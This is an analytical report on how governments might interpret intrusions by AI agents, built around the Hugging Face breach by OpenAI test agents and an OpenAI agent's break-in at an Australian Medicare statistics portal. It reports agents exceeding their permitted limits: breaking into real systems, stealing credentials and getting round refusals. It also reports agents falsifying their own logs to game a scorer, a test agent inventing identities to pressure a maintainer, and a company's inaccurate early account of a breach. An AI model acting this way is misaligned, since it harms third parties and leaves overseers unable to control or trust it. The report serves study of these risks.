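# AI agents inside government and infrastructure networks: how states interpret an intrusion

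## What an intrusion by an AI agent is and why its meaning is disputed

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps, with little or no human direction between them. In the summer of 2026, the American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers without being told to. Suppose a power grid operator finds an agent in its network during a tense week between its country and a rival state. Engineers trace the agent to an AI company in the rival state, which confirms that the agent is its own but says nobody ordered it to enter the grid.

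The target state now has to decide what the intrusion into its grid means, and the company's answer is of limited help. An honest company would give that answer after an accident, but a company would also give it if its own government had secretly asked for the operation, or if a customer had misused the model without the company's knowledge. The trace is also of limited help because it leads to the model's developer, while the target state wants to know who, if anyone, gave the instructions.

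### Five explanations for one intrusion

The target state will probably suspect the developer's home state first. Intelligence services routinely break into foreign networks, and at least one has apparently used agents to do it. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, described a campaign that Anthropic made public in late 2025, in which hackers sponsored by the Chinese state manipulated Anthropic's model, Claude, into attacking about 30 organisations, including banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They got into a small number of them. People oversaw the campaign, but Anthropic estimated that agents did 80 to 90 percent of the work on their own. China rejected the accusation, and a spokesman for its embassy in Washington, quoted by the Al Habtoor Research Centre, said that tracing cyberattacks is complex. It was complex in this case because the model was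 American and the alleged sponsor Chinese, so an investigator who had identified only the model would have suspected the wrong country.

A criminal may be using the agent. Developers sell access to their models to the public, and some tools for automated hacking are free. On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned that hackers were using an open-source AI framework to automate intrusions from reconnaissance to data theft, according to AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*. In January 2026 attackers used Claude to identify monitoring interfaces at a Mexican water utility but then failed to get into its operational controls, as reported in Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. A criminal intrusion calls for police work and perhaps an extradition request, provided that no state is behind it. But investigators can identify the infrastructure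 and methods used in an intrusion and still not know whether a state was directing the people who used them, as the Al Habtoor Research Centre points out.

Another possibility is that the company is telling the truth and its agent exceeded its task. After its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, in July 2026, OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) of "dangerous actions that no human directed". Amigo (2026), a researcher at the think tank AthenaLab, argues that intrusions which nobody ordered or authorised do not amount to a cyberattack in the classic sense. That classification is defensible, but the grid operator cannot apply it because it does not know whether the agent had orders.

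The agent may also have escaped everyone's control, including its developer's. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, describes how this might happen in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*. An agent could start running on another company's hardware, either by paying for the service or by using it unnoticed, and its developer could then no longer switch it off. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, considers a takeover of the internet by such agents unlikely anytime soon, because the most capable models need massive data centres and few places in the world could host them. This objection would weaken if such models came to need less computing power. The 2026 disclosures describe less extreme cases, in which both companies were able to halt their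 tests once they understood what was happening. That ability matters to the target state because a developer that can stop its agent on request can act to end the intrusion as well as promise to.

Finally, someone may have wanted the evidence to point to the company. A third state could stage a false flag, an operation made to look like someone else's, by renting or stealing access to the developer's model and leaving the two rivals to accuse each other. The developer's home state could also disguise a real operation as a company's accident, an excuse that is easier to believe now that companies have had real accidents. Both possibilities are conjecture so far, but a suspicious government would consider them.

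The explanations can overlap. A spy agency might send an agent to read a ministry's mail, and the agent might also enter a power company's network on the way. The agency ordered the first intrusion but not the second, so it helps to consider each target separately. Unauthorised access by an agent is a directed intrusion if a person or a state pointed the agent at that target, and an unordered intrusion if nobody told it to enter.

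### How an agent reaches a network nobody sent it to

Intrusions that no one ordered are new enough to need explaining. In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. According to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, each agent has its own language model, tools, permissions, data sources and memory, and uses them to select actions such as editing a file, filling in a form or pressing a button.

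These parts work in a loop. The model receives a goal and generates an action, such as a request for a document. Software carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model, which generates the next action. This sometimes continues for days. The software feeds back a refusal like any other result, and the model may well generate an attempt by another route. An employee who is denied access usually understands that the denial is deliberate, but an agent will stop there only if its training, its instructions or some technical barrier makes it stop, and none of these is yet reliable.

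OpenAI's investigation suggests how strong the effect can be. The company was testing its models on 898 hacking problems, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. During the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents exchanged notes on an improvised message board, and 93 percent of the problems they discussed came from those 198. The agents rarely abandoned a problem, even one that looked impossible. As some of them put more effort into reasoning, they turned to riskier methods and eventually broke into other companies' systems.

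Wrong information about its surroundings can lead an agent to the same result. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with an outside contractor, they did. One agent, unable to reach its assigned target, scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into a real company's application. It stopped when it recognised that the machine was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. In another exercise, an older model also recognised that its target was real but carried on. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, found six in which a model had entered real systems, and saw no sign in any of them of a model pursuing a goal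 of its own.

In all these tests, somebody had told the agents to attack something. But an agent can also gain unauthorized access while doing an ordinary task. *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, from BOL News, reports that the OpenAI agent that got round a refusal from an Australian government statistics portal in June 2026 was working on questions about health data and public spending.

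Some specialists dislike the word "rogue" for these cases. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told reporters that the agents did what their developers had trained them to do, inside test environments with very lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the Hugging Face case negligence. Gulf News carried both views. Both men seem right about the blame, and their point affects how a target state should interpret the company's statement in the hypothetical. The company can truthfully say that nobody ordered the intrusion and still be at fault for it.

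### Spying, preparing for sabotage, and sabotage

Knowing who sent the agent would not establish what it was doing in the grid. Spying means copying information. Preparing for sabotage means gaining and keeping access that would let someone cause damage later. Sabotage is the damage itself, and people usually notice it. Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* recounts a case from January 2024, when attackers guessed the password to a control screen in Muleshoe, Texas, and a water tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes.

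Spying and preparing for sabotage are much harder to tell apart from inside the network, because both require the intruder to get in, learn how the network is laid out, collect passwords and avoid notice. A diagram of a substation is useful for either purpose. The difference lies in what the intruder plans to do later, and that plan may not be stored anywhere on the victim's machines. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers, whom they track under the name Volt Typhoon, had been inside US infrastructure networks for at least five years, preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. Hammer, who cites that finding, also notes that no cyberattack has ever blacked out the US grid. Years of access without any damage are what one would expect from either a spy or a saboteur waiting for orders.

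Analysts can draw some conclusions from the choice of target. A pump controller holds few secrets, so an intruder who stays there for years is probably interested in the pump itself rather than in information. This reasoning is less reliable when the intruder is an AI agent. The Anthropic agent that scanned 9,000 systems attacked one of them because it found a way in, and it would have been a mistake to read a strategy into that choice. Scale makes the problem worse, and the Al Habtoor Research Centre warns that if automated tools entered several sectors at once, the target state might mistake the activity for preparation for a major crisis.

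Defenders may also have little time to wait and see what an intruder does. Grids run on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and switchgear. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting firm, tested two advanced AI models against such equipment in an isolated laboratory in Virginia. The models reached their objectives in all eight scenarios. In one, they went from breaching the outer edge of the network to acting inside the industrial control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, they found a supervisory system that already had trusted connections to 14 industrial devices, and through it they could change what operators saw on their screens and send commands to the machines. A defender cannot know whether an intruder in that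 position will only observe or will act.

The laboratory result has limits, since people set the boundaries of the test and had to approve each risky step. Some defences also held. In one trial, a local control setting kept the models from starting a motor remotely. Still, a government that finds an agent in its grid cannot count on a long delay between access and damage.

### Attribution, crisis stability and inadvertent escalation

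Attribution means establishing which machine, which people and which state, if any, lie behind an intrusion. Investigators start with technical traces and work outward to people and politics, which takes time. When the intruder is an AI agent, they may find that nobody wanted access to that network, a possibility they did not have to consider when every intruder was a person or a person's program.

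Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side in a crisis feels pressed to strike first. It falls when a government suspects that it will lose something by waiting, such as electricity for its air defences. Inadvertent escalation happens when a conflict grows because one side crosses a line it did not know about or did not mean to cross. The grid hypothetical could involve both inadvertent escalation and a loss of crisis stability. The company's agent crosses the line by accident, and the target state, which sees preparation for an attack, feels pressure to act before it loses electricity.

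### What kinds of evidence there are

No known intrusion by an AI agent acting without orders has caused a military crisis. Anyone predicting how a government would interpret such an intrusion therefore has to rely on several kinds of evidence, each missing something important.

Incident reports come closest. They establish that unordered intrusions happen, and they often explain how. But much of the detail comes from developers writing about themselves, although METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research independently investigated the OpenAI agents. The count is also surely incomplete. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations that its models had entered, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The known victims are private companies and a government friendly to the United States, so the reports reveal little about how a hostile government would have reacted.

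Laboratory tests measure what agents can do, not what they are likely to do. The security firm Frenos ran 16,980 tests on ten models and found that the three best commercial ones produced workable plans for attacking water and power systems about 90 percent of the time. According to Yeni Şafak, Frenos stressed that the plans sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access the models did not have, and that the work did not show a model choosing a target or carrying out an attack without human direction. Booz Allen's models did move real equipment, but a person approved each dangerous step, and neither firm was studying an agent that strays from its instructions.

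Older intrusions and false alarms frightened governments in a way the recent incidents did not, so they show how officials reasoned when they had partial information and real weapons. These older cases involved no AI agents, and because none ended in nuclear war, they may make officials look calmer than they would be in a future case.

Researchers can use legal and strategic theory to work out what would have to be true for an accident to become a conflict and which rules a state could invoke in the process, but not to estimate how likely that outcome is. Wargames and surveys let them study the decision more directly. For example, they can give two groups the same fictional attack, tell only one group who was responsible, and compare what the groups choose to do. But wargame players know that no one will die if they choose badly, and few survey respondents will ever have to make such a decision.

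## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: nine days without a known culprit

On Saturday 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production servers. Hugging Face cut them off on Monday 13 July and reported the break-in to law enforcement, but neither company realised that the agents were OpenAI's until 20 July. Both companies later published detailed timelines, so readers can compare what each knew on a given day.

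The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack on a practice target. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without internet access. It had switched off some of their safeguards to measure the most they could do. The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

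| Date (2026) | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to agents scanning the research network; the test continues | |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal software store, and shut it down | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet from the rebuilt store | |
| 11–13 July | Nobody notices the intrusion | Agents steal credentials and take control of servers; staff cut them off on 13 July |
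| 16 July | | The company discloses the breach and says it does not know which model was behind it |
| 17 July | Staff ask Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data | |
| 19 July | A new alert leads staff back to the test | |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials and get in touch | The company replies that it has already replaced two of them |
| 21 July | The company announces that its models were responsible | |

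Published accounts give different start dates, mostly because they date different events. METR, which investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood, counts from 7 July, when OpenAI began launching the test runs. OpenAI's record shows agents on the internet just after midnight on 8 July. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), begins at 02:28 on 9 July, with activity on an outside machine that the agents were using as a base. The agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face itself early on 11 July. By Hugging Face's count, the campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent roughly the second half inside the company's systems. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Can AI actually go rogue* (2026) counts only five days between detection and attribution, but it dates detection to 16 July,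 the day of the public disclosure.

### What Hugging Face could see

To Hugging Face, the agents looked like a skilled and hostile team. They worked through a weekend, and in under 13 hours they went from running commands on one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers. They collected credentials for the company's private network, code repositories and messaging platform, and copied private source code. They also left investigators little to trace. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), they set up no servers of their own and passed commands and results through public websites. The outside machine they used as a base belonged to another company's customer, whose application they had also broken into.

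A few details suggested a less hostile intruder. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the reconstruction, noticed that the agents had sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to concern hacking tests. But a careful spy might also avoid breaking things, and a criminal might want hacking material.

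In its disclosure on 16 July, Hugging Face correctly reported that AI agents ran the whole operation and that their software seemed to derive from a security research tool. It did not know which model the agents used. It mentioned two possibilities, a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Both implied an attacker who wanted to get in. Hugging Face did not mention the real explanation, that a developer's unreleased prototype was trying to pass a test.

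The scale probably made that explanation harder to think of. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, 7,677 of them on 11 July, according to noze's daily figures. Hugging Face attributed them to "the agent", in the singular. METR had access to OpenAI's files, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the improvised message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of the work on. No person was in charge, but an investigator who saw that division of labour would normally infer an organisation with somebody running it.

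Even with the logs, Hugging Face and OpenAI slightly misjudged the agents' motive. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had come to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI (2026) gave the same explanation when it admitted responsibility. METR found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Agents had already worked out how to produce the answers by cheating, but they believed a scorer would check how they had obtained them, and they hoped to find clues about the scoring at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. The agents therefore broke in because of a mistaken belief that appeared only in their reasoning and messages, most of which Hugging Face could not see.

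METR's numbers are estimates. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and agreed with the company on seven questions. The team had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates to be covered and could remove confidential material from the report. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

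### How the two investigations met

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the breach on 17 July, as a worried customer. Two days later, an alert about unusual account activity in OpenAI's research systems led its staff to ExploitGym, and they began stopping the test that evening. They had not yet found any link to Hugging Face. They then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1.

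On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had taken them. It also reported that its investigation had found the network name of OpenAI's internal software store and the same Organization 1 account. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights the irony that OpenAI discovered it was responsible while trying to help.

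The three matches varied in strength. Two intruders can steal the same password, and OpenAI wrote only that the shared credentials made a common incident possible. The network name was more specific, but it would have been risky for Hugging Face to rely on it alone, because OpenAI could have been the source, another victim whose machine the intruder was passing through, or the target of a false flag. The storage account made a coincidence much less likely. OpenAI's internal record of agents doing the same things at the same times settled the matter, but Hugging Face could not have obtained it without OpenAI's cooperation.

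Some press reports suggest that OpenAI knew before 20 July, the date it gave. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, citing two people who spoke to Reuters, put the realisation at 16 July, after Hugging Face's post. Forlini, also drawing on Reuters, wrote that it came after the post and that employees began to see signs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, which fits OpenAI's date. METR did not examine how OpenAI conducted its investigation, so the evidence for the exact moment comes largely from the company itself.

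### The warnings OpenAI already had

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that in late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the software store to exchange messages and reach other machines. The staff on call still advised that the test did not have to stop.

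Heavy agent activity crashed the store late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within about a day. OpenAI later wrote that the leaders handling the July incident had not understood the message board or its significance.

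When OpenAI enquired on 17 July, the staff who asked could have been unaware that their company was involved, even though its files had contained signs of trouble for weeks. A suspicious government that later obtained those files might not believe this. It would see that staff had watched agents escape their limits and let them continue, and it could reasonably ask whether they had wanted the result.

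In May, other OpenAI agents working on unrelated tasks had found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and used them to set up a relay on its platform. OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July intrusion, but an investigator who came across the activity in Hugging Face's records could easily have taken it for reconnaissance six weeks before the attack.

OpenAI's records are also imperfect proof of innocence. METR found that about 7 percent of the agents whose transcripts it studied had tampered with them, making the log show one command while another ran. These cases were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the test's scorer, but METR could not rule out having missed others. A developer that offered its logs to a foreign government would have to explain why the government should trust logs that the agents had learned to falsify.

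### Investigating with a Chinese model

Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse the intrusion, since reading more than 17,000 logged events by hand would have taken days. It first tried leading commercial models, which Forlini identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. They refused much of the work because the requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours and sent no stolen credentials outside the company.

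The model also affected what the investigators could find. The agents had disguised their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs turned up only a quarter of the secrets they had taken, and decoding the traffic revealed the rest.

A government could face the same obstacle with more at stake. If its country had no comparable model, it might have to choose between a foreign company's service and an open-weight model, possibly from a rival country. The foreign service might refuse to help and would receive sensitive evidence. Running the rival's model locally would keep the evidence at home, but ministers might hesitate to rely on its analysis if the rival was a suspect. After the culprit was known, OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its programme for vetted security defenders, which may help in future.

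### Rogue agents, negligence or a normal accident

After OpenAI's announcement, commentators disagreed about what kind of event the intrusion was. Many news outlets used the word "rogue", including Deutsche Welle in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, made the case more carefully. It placed this and similar incidents at Level 2 on the institute's scale for loss of control of AI, which runs from Level 0 (normal operation) to Level 5 (a fundamental breakdown of control). It did so mainly because the agents had obtained access and resources that nobody had authorised them to have.

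In the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, Esti Peshin, who used to run the cyber division of Israel Aerospace Industries, rejected the word "rogue" for the agents. In Peshin's view, a rogue system would have lasting goals of its own and would work to evade human oversight, whereas these agents had a narrow task and weakened safeguards. METR later found, however, that agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, joined in anyway and experimented with falsifying their records. They were still trying to pass the test, so "rogue" describes their disregard for limits better than their aims.

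Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, blamed the company. In the institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she argued that basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident and that talk of autonomous machines was a "convenient framing" for OpenAI. The technical report, published on 26 August, strongly supports her argument. Besides the missed warnings, the report includes OpenAI's conclusion that the system it now uses to monitor its agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

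OpenAI may have been negligent without committing a crime. Schneier, a security expert, asked why prosecutors were not charging the company under the main American anti-hacking law. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* that the basic hacking offence in British law requires an intention to gain unauthorised access, which OpenAI does not appear to have had. That offence is therefore a poor fit for carelessness in building or containing an agent.

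*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) offers a third reading. The term "normal accident" comes from Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that very complex technological systems will sometimes fail badly even under flawless management. The foundation compares the case with the Morris worm of 1988, a Cornell student's program that was meant to measure the early internet but disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. That incident led to the creation of the first computer emergency response team. The foundation hopes for a similar result now and warns against banning whole categories of experiment.

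Perrow's idea is better at predicting that such accidents will recur than at explaining this one. OpenAI's management had flaws, and stopping the test on 27 June might have prevented the break-in. The Morris case is also less innocent than it sounds, since a Cornell commission found that the student had shown "reckless disregard" for the consequences.

The choice of word could affect what a wronged government demands. If it accepted that the company had been negligent, it could seek compensation and better controls from the company without treating the intrusion as a hostile act by the company's country. But everyone in this debate assumed that nobody had ordered the attack, because the victim and the developer both said so, whereas a government facing a rival would first have to be persuaded of that.

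### What other developers found

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records, and on 30 July Anthropic announced the intrusions into three organisations, the earliest from April. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later search of about 481 million transcripts turned up a fourth case in August, dating from January. The Hugging Face intrusion went unattributed for only nine days, compared with months in these cases. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and disclosed it publicly, which gave OpenAI an incident to compare with its own activity.

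The Institute for Security and Technology observed in early August that the incidents it had studied all involved models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Meta were absent from its list, perhaps because their agents had behaved better, or perhaps because nobody had looked as hard for incidents involving them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers, although that figure includes faked results and other misbehaviour well short of an intrusion.

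One case on the institute's list involved a government directly. The UK AI Security Institute, a state body, was testing agents that were allowed to use the internet. One of them tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. Nobody had told the agent to do this. If the maintainer had worked for an unfriendly state, investigators would have traced the deception to a British government test, and Britain would have had to explain that it was unintended.

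### From a company's reaction to a state's

Hugging Face reacted calmly once it learned that OpenAI's models were behind the breach. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" at OpenAI, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A few days later, he asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million in computing resources for cyber defence, ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported. American officials responded through domestic channels. A House subcommittee requested a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general instructed OpenAI to preserve its records.

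This outcome was easier to reach because both companies are American, OpenAI was already a customer, and Hugging Face could check the explanation against its own logs. Schneier suggested that the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model would have caused "an international crisis". Schneier gave no argument for this, but there is a possible reason in how the companies made the match. Hugging Face told OpenAI, the eventual culprit, which credentials it had replaced and which outside accounts appeared in its records. A defence ministry would be reluctant to share such details with a company from a rival state because they would reveal how much the ministry's investigators knew, so the ministry might never learn that the records matched.

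Like Hugging Face, a ministry would struggle to identify the model and to infer a motive from the intruder's movements, and it would depend on the developer's records. Intelligence agencies might identify the culprit sooner, since they have sources that Hugging Face lacked, but they would also have more enemies to consider.

Hugging Face's patience is much weaker evidence of how a government would respond. After 13 July, the company had shut the agents out and could wait for an explanation. It had no armed forces to put on alert and no rival to deter, and its lawful options were to repair its systems, warn its users and call the police. A government could do far more in those nine days, and if it believed that other intruders were still inside its networks, its advisers might press it to act before it had an explanation.

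## What governments said when a developer's agent entered their systems

Australia's government learned in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its websites three months earlier. Unlike Hugging Face, the government had armed forces, intelligence services and prosecutors, but it responded with a review, a complaint to the company and a request for legal advice. American and Indian authorities reported related cases over the next few weeks. They also treated the agents as a security problem that companies had caused, and did not accuse a foreign state.

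### The break-in at the Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. It gave the model research questions of the kind users might ask, including how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was meant to answer from published statistics. In a later account, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces at length, OpenAI said the model had trouble finding the figure and took actions the company had not authorised.

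The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a national statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with aggregate figures on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts the break-in between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia. Most accounts give the date as 18 June because it was still that day in California.

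The website blocked some of the agent's requests. The agent then found that it could send commands through the public reporting interface, without an account or password, and the server would run them. It read internal files and source code, and wrote files to the server. According to OpenAI, the agent was still looking for the spending figure.

If staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, had noticed the intrusion at the time, they would have seen an unknown visitor get in before dawn, study how the system worked and test whether it could leave a file behind. If they had called the statistics agency, they would have learned that the same visitor had just tried to get in there. A spy or someone preparing for sabotage would do much the same. The agent's searches might have revealed its interest in skin medicines, but that would not have explained why a researcher needed to write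 files to a government server.

Nobody spotted the breach, although Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that it was "not super-sophisticated". *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age, 2026) reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered it if OpenAI had not sent an email.

### Nine days from a public inbox to the prime minister's office

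OpenAI found the Australian break-in while reviewing old test runs after the Hugging Face intrusion. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 1 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles. Marles later said Altman had not mentioned the breach, according to a Guardian report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach when they met.

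The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in, going by the date in California. OpenAI sent it to an address for the public to report security flaws. It had five paragraphs and ended with "Best". Kwon told the inquiry that he did not think AI had helped write it, but HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, relaying Guardian Australia, reports that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI for parts of the text. People reviewed the final version and sent it.

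Services Australia checked that inbox once a day. Its staff missed the email on Thursday 10 September and found it on Friday afternoon. After the weekend they began testing whether the flaw was real, and the agency's head of information security warned other executives of "a potential vulnerability". On 15 September staff confirmed the flaw and informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. Information Age found that the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach from New York on the evening of 23 September, already the 24th in Australia.

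Most of these details come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, after a senator asked for them. The messages also show that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

The delay within the government was probably due partly to how OpenAI presented the news. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" in its email and sent it to an inbox for vulnerability reports. Staff appear to have treated it as a routine report of that kind, checking the flaw and starting repairs, even though OpenAI also wrote that a model had already used the flaw to read internal files. If the same staff had found the intruder themselves, they would have started with the intrusion and asked who was behind it.

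In this case the misunderstanding, if it was one, made the news seem less alarming. In a hostile country, the same kind of email could cause more alarm. If an American company sent a ministry there an unsolicited offer of evidence about a break-in at the ministry, officials might take it for a trick to get inside their network.

### What Australia's leaders and OpenAI said

In the transcript *Press conference* (2026), Australian Prime Minister Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable". He had told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern" and complained that the company had taken "way too long" to notify the government. He also called the manner of the notification unacceptable. He described the agent as one might describe a stubborn person, saying it "didn't accept no for an answer".

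Marles, acting prime minister while Albanese was abroad, was more reassuring. He told reporters that the impact was "relatively minor" because the agent had reached aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes that remark and also reports that he called the matter "utterly unacceptable". The article applies that phrase to the breach in one sentence and apparently to OpenAI's late notice in another.

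The two leaders' remarks are compatible, since both thought the damage was small and that OpenAI had behaved badly. A government can hold a company accountable on that basis without treating the intrusion as an attack by the company's country.

OpenAI worded its explanation in several ways. On 24 September, a spokesperson told Information Age that its models "took actions we did not intend". Four days later, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) described access "in ways they were not authorised to". At the October hearing, Kwon said the models had accessed the sites "in ways they were not directed to", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*.

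Nobody in Australia seems to have cared about the difference between an intrusion that a company's leaders did not authorise and one that nobody at the company ordered. A suspicious government might, because leaders can truthfully say they did not intend or authorise an intrusion that an employee secretly ordered. Only Kwon's wording addresses whether anyone gave the order, and he was relying on the company's own records.

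A journalist asked Albanese whether a state or someone else was behind the agent. By then he had already told the press conference that the incident began when OpenAI's research team used an internal model to look into public spending on medicines. He presented this as fact, but it was OpenAI's explanation. Australian investigators could confirm that the flaw existed and that the agent had written files to the server, but they could not learn from the server what OpenAI had asked the model to do. The company had offered supporting evidence in its first email, but the announcement came two days after Services Australia first asked for details, so there was little time to examine any.

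Albanese announced measures concerning the company and Australia's own procedures. A taskforce led by his department would review how the government responds to cyber incidents involving AI. The government would also seek advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. Lessons from the incident would inform a planned law on AI standards.

Some early reassurances went too far. Marles said the system had "not been in any way compromised", but an outsider had run commands on the server and written files to it, which most security engineers would call a compromise. Albanese made a narrower claim that was easier to defend, that the available evidence showed no broader compromise of Services Australia's network.

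Marles also described the agents' activity on three other Australian government sites as "entirely normal" and said it involved only public information, Information Age reported. But in its post, as reproduced by IT-Online, OpenAI said agents had found an exposed access key at the Victorian Department of Health and used it to query a reporting system. OpenAI was unsure how much of that information should have been accessible. It also said that a crime statistics site in New South Wales had returned configuration details and operational logs, and that agents had tried and failed to get round access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, though the data they did download appeared to be public. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites.

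### How OpenAI's account changed

OpenAI gave conflicting accounts of what the agent took from the Medicare portal in its first email and its public post, written 18 days apart. The email is quoted below from Information Age, and the post from IT-Online.

| | Email of 10 September | Post of 28 September |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records | No evidence of access | No evidence of access |
| Credentials | No evidence of access | The model retrieved credentials |
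| Internal files | The model read parts of program files and settings, and obtained a list of files | The model retrieved internal files and reviewed source code |
| Changes to the server | The model created a small test file | The model wrote files |

The reversal on credentials is the most serious difference. A Reuters report in The Business Times, *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*, also quoted the post's admission that the model had retrieved them. An intruder who has copied credentials may be able to return after the owner has repaired the original flaw. Anyone at Services Australia who relied on the email would have had less reason to replace the credentials.

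The email OpenAI sent Australia was wrong on an important point, though this may have been an honest mistake. OpenAI wrote that its review had "found no evidence", which left room for later discoveries, and it had a huge quantity of records to search. By early October, AI models were examining about 50 petabytes of data in the wider review, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. But OpenAI had known about the incident for about four weeks when it sent the email. It had delayed partly because, as Kwon told the inquiry, it wanted to "understand more of the facts" before contacting those affected.

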